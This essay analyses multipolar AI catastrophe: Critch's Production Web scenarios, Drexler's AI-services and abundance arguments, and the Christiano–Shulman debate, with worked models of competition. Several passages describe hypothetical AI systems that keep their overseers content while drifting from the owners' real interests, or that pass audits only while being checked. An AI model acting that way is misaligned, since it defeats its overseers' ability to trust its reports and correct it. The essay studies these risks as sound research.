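# Governance remedies for multipolar failure in a world of AI services

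## AI services, multipolar failure and processes that no single agent drives

Multipolar failure is a catastrophe that arises from the interaction of many AI-enabled actors, such as companies or states, none of which is its main cause. Most writing on AI catastrophe has instead dealt with a single, highly capable system that pursues its own goal and overpowers everybody. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a small, real example of multipolar failure. Trading algorithms from various companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. On their account, no one in particular was responsible. People intervened afterwards and reversed the damage, which may not always be possible.

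Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had described the extreme version two years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The paper tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single human or machine is the cause. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks advanced AI can take the form of AI services, meaning many bounded systems that each perform a task, instead of one unified agent with its own goals. Replacing a unified agent with services would not remove Critch's worry, because his stories don't depend on a rogue agent.

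### Intelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from how engineers produce AI systems and what people use them for, rather than from what an artificial mind might want. He argues that advances in AI let people automate human tasks bit by bit, including the parts of AI research that still need people. AI research will therefore speed up bit by bit, and the gains will compound across many tools and teams without any one system rewriting itself. Earlier writers had expected a self-improving agent to drive this progress. Drexler sees little use for one, because AI services will include the development of new services. He calls the end state comprehensive AI services.

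A service in this sense delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translation system might draw on psychology, history and chemistry, but use that knowledge only to turn one text into another. More training would make it specialise further in translation, since off-task work wastes computation. This matters for safety because an agent with an open-ended goal has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, while a system with one job, a budget and a deadline does not.

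In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler develops this into a division of roles modelled on human institutions. His essay on what he calls open agencies gives the example of building a factory. Several AI systems compete to draw up plans and find fault with each other's. Humans choose among the plans, with AI advisers pointing out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out the pieces, such as ordering the steel or scheduling the cranes, each with a fixed authority and budget. Other systems check the results, and the humans revise the plan. One very capable model could in principle fill several of these roles. The arrangement provides the safety, because critics and monitors have jobs that set them against the systems they watch, so no single component has to be trustworthy.

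Drexler (2019) argues that competition will push people to hand over what he calls tactical decisions to AI systems, such as guiding missiles or trading in fast markets, because speed matters there and those who hold back may lose. He argues that people need not hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and quality matters more than speed. A system that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options, and even a leader in a hurry has time to choose among them.

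The guide *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* places Drexler's writing "one stage upstream" of both prediction and prescription, and describes it as an attempt to show readers what people could build. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, a retrospective on the 2019 report, Drexler writes that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

### Processes that carry on whoever runs them

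Critch uses the term robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, for a process that continues regardless of which agents carry out its steps, and that resumes when something disturbs one of them. He gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the path and those at the back follow, so the roles of leader and follower persist even as different people fill them during the walk.

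In the restaurant example, if you want to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade that person to leave the group. Critch suspects that some AI risks work the same way, and that correcting or shutting down individual companies may be harder, and do less good, than changing the conditions under which all of them operate.

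Such a process is kept on course by a control loop, which uses feedback to correct departures, as a thermostat does with temperature. In an economy, competitive pressure to produce can serve as the control loop. Firms that adopt faster processes take business from slower firms, so production as a whole speeds up, whichever firms are involved. The loop pushes towards full automation even if nobody aims for it. Critch warns against treating the loop as an agent with wishes, and he does not think all such processes are bad. He endorses a proposal by Clark and Hadfield to set up market-like competition among suppliers of AI regulation, which he reads as an attempt to start a protective process that could keep up with the technology.

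Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, emphasizes roles and market structure. To explain a multipolar failure, he would ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in and whether unions exist. He would not expect the conduct of particular firms to explain the failure fully.

### The Production Web

Critch's main example is the Production Web, a network of automated companies that trade with one another, stop needing humans and use up the resources humans need to live.

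1. Technology companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, some chief executives among them.
2. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions fall behind. In the version that Critch and Russell tell, some of these firms hold on to human workers out of idealism, and fail because they cannot match their automated competitors' prices.
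3. The automated firms, which can strike deals faster with each other than with anyone else, form an economy of their own. It covers materials, real estate, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, and it can run with no input from outside. One firm develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. The remaining employees leave with generous retirement packages.
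4. Human-managed banks are too slow for this trade, so the firms switch to digital currencies and auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it very hard to show harm under competition law that looks to consumer welfare. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.
5. People eventually agree that the companies are on a course incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and bound up with the supply of basic needs, and nobody can stop them.
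6. The companies no longer need to keep humans content, and less and less of what they make benefits anyone. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which humans need and machines do not, run down until people cannot live.

Each company's objective is, loosely, to maximise production in its sector. Its actual objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices early in the software boom.

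*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an economic reason why firms that had served customers well would stop doing so. Labour has long received about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. On this account, the economy looks after people largely because it depends on them as workers and buyers. Firms that buy from machines and sell to machines no longer depend on people in this way, so they lose the ordinary commercial reason to care whether there is drinkable water.

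Critch then describes two variants of the story. In the first, coding assistants replace programmers and even chief technology officers before management software arrives. In the second, some banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports on spending. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, while stricter countries either follow or lose significance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which retells the story, explains that countries relax their rules because automated firms bring in huge revenue and need no schools or hospitals. Both variants end the same way as the basic version.

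The fastest variant takes about two years. A fictional company issues a digital currency and gives away software for automated bargaining to get the currency circulating. Developers use the software to set up decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on code and self-executing contracts. There are five of these organisations by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They build free houses and robotic farms, which delights nearly everyone. Early in the second year, the organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. The conditions for automated bargaining are closer to existing than they were in 2021, though the factories are still fiction. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) discusses Moltbook, a site where AI agents post to one another at large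 scale, and raises the question of what will happen when such agents get a currency to trade in.

Critch's four stories illustrate a claim about how strong one control loop is. That claim is open to doubt, and four stories by one author that end the same way do not count as four pieces of evidence for it. A reviewer who admired Critch's post objected that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real firms can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers can revolt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly faults scenarios of gradual human disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

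Both objections concern the pace of change more than its direction. Sluggish incumbents delay the change, possibly for a long time in some industries, but they defeat the argument only if they can outlast the pressure on them. The basic story requires only software that can run a firm and robots that can build most things, rather than endless progress. Ordinary competition would then be enough to bring about the outcome. However, the stories include no estimate of how strong the pressure is or how much resistance it would meet, so they show that the outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

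### Why bounded services do not prevent it

In a version of Drexler's factory where every system behaves perfectly, the purchasing service buys steel within its budget and stops, the monitors report honestly, and the owner chooses among good plans. The owner chooses a plan that drops the human sign-off on purchases, because a rival has dropped its own and now delivers sooner. A year later, the owner also chooses a plan to buy only from suppliers whose systems can settle a contract in seconds. Other owners in the industry are offered similar plans, and the firms of those who decline shrink. Every service has worked as instructed, yet management software has spread, slower firms have lost, and automated firms have begun to trade mainly among themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a similar process, in which companies make one department at a time more efficient without ever planning to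 automate fully.

Drexler's safety argument is about what goes on inside a system, whereas the Production Web depends on which organisations survive. Bounding a task removes the system's reason to acquire resources, but not the customer's. Drexler acknowledges this in his 2019 report, where he expects human organisations that employ AI services to pursue "hotly" the goals that a bounded service has no use for, such as acquiring resources. He also warns that people may build open-ended "money-maximizers", that services that depend on one another may gradually develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and that where success means demand for a system's output, the most appealing advice will often be harmful. But he does not work out what a whole economy of such customers would do. The guide to his writing lists economic concentration, and the ways a hypercapable world might go badly wrong,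 among the questions he says little about.

Drexler also claims that leaders will keep control of strategy. They may well, but it would not help much. In Critch's story, the boards are still in place near the end, but they are "concerned and overwhelmed". Companies lose control through purchasing, pricing and negotiation, which are fast, repeated decisions and therefore tactical by Drexler's own test. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage, and perhaps unable to compete at all. A board that makes only the large choices is then left with options that all keep the company competing in the same way. Better advice might show all the boards where this competition leads, but acting on it would take an agreement among them, which no company's own services can supply. Drexler concedes something close to this in the open-agency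 essay, where he writes that making catastrophically dangerous goals unachievable "may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve".

### Where to intervene

Critch gives two explanations of the same extinction and holds that both are correct, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce caused humans to lose control and then to die out.

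One kind of intervention targets the agents, ensuring that all of them have strong enough preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. The other targets the process, reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways for agents to deal with one another. Critch calls the two complementary and "arguably necessary". If only some firms have scruples and the pressure stays high, those firms lose ground to the others. Lowering the pressure slows the drift towards marginalisation, but nothing reverses it if firms remain indifferent to people. Other researchers dispute the need for both, arguing that AI systems which truly served their owners would never take part in such a process. Critch admits that the work on pressure has barely started. Someone still has to work out what level would be tolerable in a given industry, and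 what the parties would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative than the old one.

Drexler proposes changing what rivals stand to gain and what they have to fear. He argues that AI could expand production so far that getting a bigger share matters much less than making sure the expansion happens, and that no one can be confident of winning an AI race. He also proposes structured transparency, meaning rules and tools that reveal agreed information to agreed parties while keeping the rest secret. A further element is defensive stability, in which defence is so visibly strong that no actor gains by attacking. He aims for what he calls a Paretotopian outcome, a reachable future that a very wide range of today's actors would strongly prefer to the present. He has mainly states and arms races in mind, so it is unclear how much of this applies to companies.

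Critch's remedy focuses more on institutions and markets. He wants research on bargaining between AI-run organisations, to help them avoid outcomes that all parties consider worse than an agreement they could have reached. He and Russell call for algorithms to be regulated in the way food and drugs are, and for one or more institutions to monitor the worldwide "algorithmic economy" and check that humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. He also wants to keep production tied to human needs by building up the human economy (the industries that serve humans but not machines) rather than the machine economy (the industries needed to build and maintain machines).

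## Whether well-aligned AI services would make new institutions unnecessary

Critch expects companies to get AI systems that do more or less what their owners want, because companies have strong commercial reasons to demand them. Researchers call this single-single alignment, meaning that one AI system does what one user or owner wants. Some of Critch's best-informed readers thought this expectation undermined his whole scenario. They argued that if every owner had such a system, the Production Web would never turn against people, and nobody would need special institutions to prevent it.

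Most of the argument took place in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted on 31 March 2021. His main critics were Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI.

### What an aligned firm does with its money

Christiano agrees that an aligned firm would automate completely, trade with other automated firms and produce about as efficiently as possible, but he doesn't see why the proceeds would stop reaching its owners. Suppose an automated steelmaker earns a fortune by selling to other automated companies. Competition forces it to make steel cheaply, but not to stop serving its shareholders. If it is aligned with them, it pays them when they ask, or spends the money on what they want.

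Christiano asks why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to Critch's overwhelmed boards where the company was heading, given that the outcome is a disaster for the people it serves. He asks the same about the ending of Critch's story, in which the machines still get their factories and electricity while people run out of food and oxygen. In his view, systems aligned with those people would surely work as hard to keep them supplied with oxygen as they had on the factories.

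Christiano thinks Critch left a necessary step out of the story, in which someone who values production as a means hands control to a system that values it as an end. He considers this an ordinary alignment failure, and the remedy would be alignment research. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, read the story the same way, but she allowed that systems faithful to different owners might deal with each other wastefully. She also thought aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, and suspected that the aligned systems would need a big head start.

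This argument works well against the story as Critch wrote it, but it assumes that firms serve their shareholders more fully than most do. Another reader pointed out that firms try to raise the share price, which can go up while the shareholder suffers. An investor may own stock in a factory that poisons their town, or in a company that traps its customers, including them. A diversified investor owns shares in rivals that gain by ruining each other. An AI system that faithfully pursued a higher share price would continue all of this. Christiano's aligned firm has to serve its owners' wider interests, such as clean air, and that would change the purpose of companies as well as the software that runs them.

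Kulveit and colleagues state that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. In the debate that followed their paper, one critic granted that aligning every AI system to the mission of some organisation could end badly for people, but held that the danger would not be existential if single-single alignment were solved for individuals. The critic argued that people could own index funds and states could tax the machines. Defenders of the paper doubted that an index fund could track such an economy. Neither measure would provide anything to a person who owns no shares and lives under a government too weak to collect the tax.

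### Governments with honest advisers

Shulman's argument is about states. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. Powers of this size regulate companies and invade small countries over matters much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman imagines giving each of them AI advisers that would at least not lie about whether AI will exterminate humanity. The advisers would tell national leaders that unregulated competition would kill them and everyone else.

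A handful of governments could then force a slowdown. They are few enough to reach a bargain, and far enough ahead of smaller rivals to give up a lot of growth without losing their lead. Shulman thinks nuclear war is a better comparison than climate change, which sceptics about international agreement tend to think of, because in both AI and nuclear war the people who make the decision expect to die if they get it wrong.

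He allowed that the balance could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could block them. He also thought that the United States and China "might well wreck the world" by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he considered this unlikely. He thought competition does its damage mainly by tempting people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom, so reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk.

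In 2021, Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese culture would not race each other to the bottom. Critch himself thought there was at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out without having chosen to. He put the chance of a single AI-enabled power taking over the world at no more than about 3%. He said both figures were much lower than three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. He showed no calculation behind either number, so they are useful mainly as a ranking, with the multipolar route at least three times as likely as the unipolar one.

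Another commenter tried to give Shulman a counterexample involving war. In it, two states hand military decisions to AI systems that are well-intentioned but bad at bargaining, and the systems recommend a policy of automatic retaliation. Something triggers the policy, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to step in. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand so much control to such incompetent systems, since an AI powerful enough for the job should be able to forecast the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system excel at everything else and assume it was good at this too.

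Later work bears on whether a small number of powers could resist competitive pressure. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025), the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented research with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition sometimes pushes states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell, of the research group GovAI, responded with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states are competing. This helps Shulman's case, which depends on there being few powers, but the model shows only that such an outcome can be stable, not that states would reach it.

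Leaders would also have to keep questioning their AI advisers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that an AI system that can only talk gains control as its user stops second-guessing it, and that how fast this happens depends on the system's own answers. A pre-launch test of whether any single answer could do much harm will miss this danger, because it grows with use. An honest adviser would not exploit a president's trust, but a president who has stopped checking can't tell whether the adviser is still honest. Even a candid adviser might not be enough. One participant in the debate over gradual disempowerment imagined an assistant that politely tells its user that humanity is losing control and that only a massive reform of government will help, then declines to give any advice that might destabilise a government.

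Shulman gives the best reason to doubt that the Production Web would be allowed to continue to the point of human extinction. But he describes a few great powers agreeing to restrain their own companies and enforcing the agreement on everyone else. Existing governments might manage that without founding a new organisation, but it would in effect be an arms-control regime. Such a regime would still be necessary, even though good advisers would make it easier to set up.

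### The board and its automated chief executive

Critch answered Christiano by describing a company whose chief executive is a good AI system. At first it meets regularly with the board, and the directors' views keep it closer to what they want. Then the board notices that the meetings are slowing the company down, and tells the chief executive to act more and more often without meeting first. The chief executive may warn that its individual decisions will match the board's wishes less well. The board reasons that "done is better than perfect" and tells it to go ahead.

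Every board in the industry does this, and each wishes the others would stop. The boards and their chief executives fail to agree on a halt, and Critch says competition law is one obstacle. So when Christiano asks why the chief executive doesn't meet with the board and explain, Critch replies that the board has cancelled the meeting.

He calls a missed agreement of this kind a bargaining failure. In his account, companies agree on simple aims such as raising production, but fail to agree on aims that are harder to express or that interfere with production, such as keeping humans alive. Each failure takes the companies a little further from what their directors care about, and the directors approve every step even though they would have preferred that no company took it.

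Christiano was not persuaded. He says that keeping a board happy from day to day while drifting away from what it really wants is a paradigm case of misalignment, and is what you would expect from a world that had made no progress on alignment. In his view, a system is misaligned if it behaves well only when somebody can check and understands that its actions will lead to its owner's death, even if it was following instructions when it skipped the meetings. He did agree that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining.

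Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Christiano treats some systems as plainly misaligned, whereas Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. Critch thinks it is unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Another reader offered a model of how near-alignment could fail, in which two AI systems each give nine-tenths of their weight to human values and one-tenth to controlling resources. If the only stable outcome between them is a ruthless contest for resources, they make the Earth uninhabitable even though both are mostly aligned. The reader doubted the model, because a system's bargaining skill should improve along with its other abilities.

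The disagreement between Critch and Christiano also depends on a factual question about how much work a check-in takes. One commenter suggested that if a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and Critch's description is fair. If correcting it takes a large part of the human effort that went into training it, the board has been holding back a badly misaligned system, and Christiano is right to call it that. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to get much harder as systems become more capable. Critch may expect them to stay easy but think companies will drop them anyway, because even a short delay loses business.

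The two sides disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for other alignment researchers, judged that the story combines a failure of alignment with a failure of coordination, and that largely fixing either one would make it implausible. Critch agreed but remains worried, because he expects people to deploy a system once it is reliable enough to protect its owner's competitive position, which is a much lower standard than being reliable enough to preserve humanity. Christiano similarly thinks many customers will be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that keeps the board content and passes the best audits that humans can follow. The case against special remedies therefore depends on a standard of alignment that neither Critch nor Christiano trusts the market to supply.

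### How slowly the ruthless would win

In Shulman's account, governments act because the danger is obvious, but Critch offered a story in which it never becomes obvious enough. Two cultures, A and B, have transformative AI, and both want to preserve human values. A subculture develops inside A that cares more about efficient business than about those values. The shift is too slight for the leaders of A and B to call a meeting about it. The subculture comes to dominate public debate in A and makes A more productive, perhaps by building fully automated companies. Eventually A starts to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power to rein the subculture in, and B lets a similar one develop to keep up. The AI systems are aligned with the subculture's members, but those people no longer put much weight on human survival, and in the end they lose control as well.

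Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also save, invest and build automated companies. Critch replied that when such people invest in gaining influence, the easiest way is often to back or copy the ruthless, which spreads ruthless methods. He also cited the writer Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than mixed ones. Christiano asked why American and Chinese widget makers would cooperate with each other more effectively than America and China do, since an American firm that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose money. Critch said that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if it benefited both. Such deals would give fast negotiators some advantage, but he never showed that it would be enough to overwhelm two countries.

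Christiano thinks advantages of this kind work "very, very slowly". In his example, the average actor saves 99% and another saves 95%, spending the difference on, say, human comfort. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the second actor's share of the world will have fallen by about half.

The exact answer depends on what the percentages apply to. In a simple continuous model, wealth earns a constant return *r* and its owner reinvests a fraction *s* of that income, so that wealth grows in proportion to e^(*srt*), where *t* is time. When the average actor's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, e^(0.99*rt*) equals 10,000. The second actor's wealth has then grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), and its share of the total has changed by a factor of

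10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

It has lost about a third of its share, and it is roughly 6,900 times richer than when it started.

If the rates instead apply to everything the actors own, once per doubling of the economy, each of the roughly 13.3 doublings multiplies the second actor's share by 0.95/0.99, and the share falls to about 0.58 of its starting value. Reaching Christiano's half would take about 17 such rounds. If the rates apply once a year and the economy grows 10% a year, 10,000-fold growth takes about 97 years, and the share falls below 2% of its starting value. A savings rate normally refers to income, so the continuous model fits better. The yearly version shows that selection is slow only if caring for people costs a small part of what the economy earns, rather than a regular fraction of everything its owners have.

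The 95% figure also matters, because Christiano put the world's present savings rate at about 25%. In the continuous model, people who kept saving at that rate while rivals reinvested everything would keep a thousandth of their original share, though they would still end up ten times richer. Christiano answers that safety and the current quality of life would cost very little in an economy growing so fast. He is probably right about the cost, but humanity would still have to save far more of its income than it does now to keep its place.

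The example covers only saving and leaves out theft and fighting, although Christiano himself named insecure property and war as the most obvious ways for such competition to do harm. He also noted that taxes usually move far more than this from savers to spenders, which would help the second actor. Both actors in the example earn the same return from the first day, whereas Critch worried that ruthless actors would gain a lead early, while AI is taking off. He agreed that supporting humans costs little in the long run. Relative wealth matters whenever the thing for sale is scarce, so people who have become 100 times richer can still lose their farmland to buyers who have become 10,000 times richer.

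### Values that slow down the people who hold them

Christiano's reasoning here applies what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals and so have no built-in disadvantage. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines where this assumption might fail. He assumes for the sake of argument that people have solved technical alignment. In this scenario, human labour is no longer competitive, but AI systems do the work on behalf of human values, much as a security guard protects children on behalf of their parents. He then asks whether the values themselves could be a handicap.

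Carlsmith separates this from competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race. All sides want a way out of an arms race, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them find one. Critch's boards are in this position, since they would all welcome a pause. But the members of the subculture in culture A like the way things are going, so an agreement to change course would offer them nothing.

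His extreme case is an actor with what he calls locust-like values, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no other use for them. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips wouldn't do that, because it needs the material. Milder handicaps include refusing to lie or steal, having a fragile human body to protect, and stopping to think about whether one is making a mistake. A company that keeps the air breathable and takes time to reconsider its plans has all of these to some degree.

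Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require somebody to prevent or restrain competition from locust-like values. This frightens him because the power to do so could also produce tyranny or stagnation. When an audience member pressed him, he admitted that it was "a little cheat-sy" to pick whichever rival suited his argument. One reader thought it about 80% likely that defence has the advantage in space, and therefore that letting locusts compete freely would lose only around 20% of the future's value. Others objected that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, or that somebody might set off a chain reaction that destroyed everything. On Earth, too, if slower actors can hold on to what they have, it matters much less that faster ones are pulling ahead, which is one reason Drexler puts so much weight on strong defences.

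Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), he argues that kindness, fairness and anger at cheats all evolved because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and that societies of AI systems might develop something similar for the same reason. He expects this only if the parties have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. But humans may not be among those roughly equal parties. A reader remarked that human cooperation developed among creatures of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Millidge accepted in the same discussion that cooperation among AI systems need not involve humans, so competition might well produce AI societies that have recognisable values but exclude us.

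### The price of staying answerable

The dispute depends on how much the handicap slows an organisation's growth. The savings model can also express this, with slower growth replacing lower saving as the handicap. If an organisation's wealth grows at a rate that is a fraction *d* below the average, it keeps 10,000^(−*d*) of its original share after total wealth has grown 10,000-fold.

| Growth rate given up in order to stay answerable to humans | Share kept after the economy grows 10,000-fold |
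|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 4% | 69% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano thinks the loss would be extremely small once alignment works. In the later debate over gradual disempowerment, a critic of the paper made the same point by comparing two groups of people. Both tell their AI to gain as much power as possible, but the second group insists on staying in charge. If alignment is solved, the second group's AI can seek power in the same way, defer to its humans about the long-run use of the resources, and spend a tiny fraction of them on keeping the humans alive. The reply was that even a faithful AI may make its owners a tempting offer to build a more powerful successor, with a 90% chance that the successor is aligned. Owners who accepted seven such offers, each with independent odds, would have about a 48% chance of still being in charge. If they refused, less careful rivals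 would still accept.

Critch expects the loss to be large, and his example of a chief executive suggests why it might grow. If an automated company takes a week to prepare a deal, its board takes a day to approve it, and the company handles one deal at a time, waiting for the board slows it by an eighth. If better software cuts the preparation to an hour and the board still needs a day, waiting slows it by 96%. Christiano would have the directors stop approving deals and keep only the final say over what the company does with its gains, which takes little time however fast the company runs. That is safe if they can trust what the system does in between. If they can't, they have to check more often and accept the delay, and nobody in the exchange estimated how long that delay would be for a real company.

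## Drexler's argument that abundance makes cooperation rational

In Critch's scenario, company boards stop meeting with their automated chief executives because a rival that skips the meetings may pull ahead. Drexler argues that rivals will soon have much less to gain from pulling ahead. If AI services can multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, rivals who share the gains will all be far richer than they are today, which gives them a common interest in sharing. He calls this Paretotopian goal alignment, after the Pareto improvement, economists' term for a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody.

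Drexler (2018) presented the argument in a talk in London and returned to it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). It runs as follows.

1. AI services greatly expand total resources.
2. Extra resources matter less to people the more they already have.
3. An actor who tries to grab most of the gains provokes opposition, and perhaps war.
4. A war could destroy the expansion, and much else besides.
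5. Rivals who see all this in advance therefore do best to aim for a division that the others will accept as reasonably fair.

*Reframing Superintelligence* and Drexler's later essays contain most of the case for the expansion itself. In the talk he mentions energy on the scale of the solar system, but he thinks cheap solar power and automated manufacturing on Earth would be enough to stop people from treating wealth as a fixed quantity.

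The evidence for diminishing returns to resources comes mostly from studies of individuals. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites a series of findings that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. It also cites research showing that many wealthy nations are past the point where using more resources does much for well-being. This is decent evidence about how much citizens benefit from growth, but much weaker evidence about how much a general values having more missiles than the other side.

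*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. By default, they might sabotage each other to gain a larger share of the world's resources, or power over the whole world. But a smaller share of an enormous total could be more than either should expect from winning. The paper limits this conclusion to cases where cooperation leads to abundance.

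### What a grab is worth

Drexler makes his case with diagrams, but it is easy to put numbers on it. Suppose two actors each hold half of everything, and each values its holdings by their natural logarithm. If the total grows by a factor *G* and an actor ends up with a share *s*, its gain is

ln(*sG*/0.5) = ln *G* + ln(2*s*).

| Share of the expanded total | Gain with 50% growth | Gain with 1,000-fold growth |
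|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| 10% | −1.20 | 5.30 |

An actor whose share of total wealth falls from half to a tenth ends up much poorer if the total grows by 50%, but 200 times as rich if it grows 1,000-fold.

The extra reward for taking 90% instead of half is about 0.59 in both columns. Growth leaves this temptation unchanged but raises what the grabber stands to lose. Suppose a failed grab sends the grabber back to its starting position. Grabbing is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than the gain from an equal split divided by the gain from a 90% share. That threshold is 41% with 50% growth, 80% with tenfold growth, and 92% with 1,000-fold growth, so the argument doesn't depend on growth actually being 1,000-fold.

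Drexler's argument depends on diminishing returns. An actor that values every extra unit equally, like Carlsmith's locusts, should try to take everything if its chance of success is above 29% in the first case or 56% in the second.

### What the loser keeps

The 92% figure assumes that a failed grabber loses the whole expansion. Suppose instead that the two actors struggle over who gets what while the factories keep running, and the loser still ends up with 10% of the expanded total. Grabbing now pays if the chance of success is above

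(ln 0.5 − ln 0.1) / (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) = ln 5 / ln 9 ≈ 73%.

The formula no longer contains *G*, so abundance has no effect on the threshold, which is 73% whether the economy grows by half or a thousandfold. This independence from growth is not specific to logarithms. If value equals minus one divided by wealth, which flattens out faster, the threshold is 90%, again regardless of growth.

Abundance matters only if fighting endangers the expansion, but even a small danger can have a large effect. If there is a 5% chance that the struggle sends both sides back to where they began, the chance of winning needed to justify fighting rises from 73% to 90% with 1,000-fold growth, but only to 74% with 50% growth. With 1,000-fold growth and a danger above about 8%, even an actor certain of beating its rival should settle for half of the total.

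A war between nuclear powers would easily put the expansion at enough risk to make fighting for a 90% share irrational. But an actor could also take 90% without a war, by producing more cheaply, buying up its rivals or stealing their designs. These methods may never put the expansion at risk, in which case Drexler's argument gives the actor no reason to stop.

Abundance also gives the losing party less reason to resist. A party offered a tenth of the total after a thousandfold expansion already gets 5.30 of the 6.91 units of log utility it would get from an equal split. If resisting might send everyone back to the start, it should resist only if it is at least 77% sure of winning an equal share. With 50% growth, by contrast, accepting a tenth would leave it worse off than today, so it has far more reason to fight. A party that expects others to give in has less to fear from taking a large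 share. In his talk, Drexler says that after such an expansion one party could take a large share and everyone would still be far ahead. He presents this as good news, but it weakens his claim that greed brings conflict.

Drexler's best reply, in the same talk, is that people object to others having vast resources because those resources tend to be used at their expense. The victims would fight for their security, because they feared what the winner might do with its 90%, whatever they thought of their own 10%. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that abundance gives rivals a motive to cooperate but doesn't make them safe from one another. He turns to verification and strong defences to provide that safety.

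### One large decision or many small ones

Drexler qualifies his use of logarithms. He imagines someone with $100,000 a year to spend who considers two possible doublings, one from $100,000 to $200,000 and the other from $100 million to $200 million. A logarithmic measure values both equally, but most people would care much more about the first. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which someone views it, which a fixed formula can't capture over such a range.

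This correction helps Drexler's argument, since from today's position the gap between half of a very large fortune and 90% of it probably looks even smaller than the logarithm implies. But the decision has to be made from today's position, because a person who already has $100 million may care quite a lot about the second hundred million. Drexler therefore requires that decision-makers face "in effect a single-step decision", and he warns that a series of small decisions is not the same thing.

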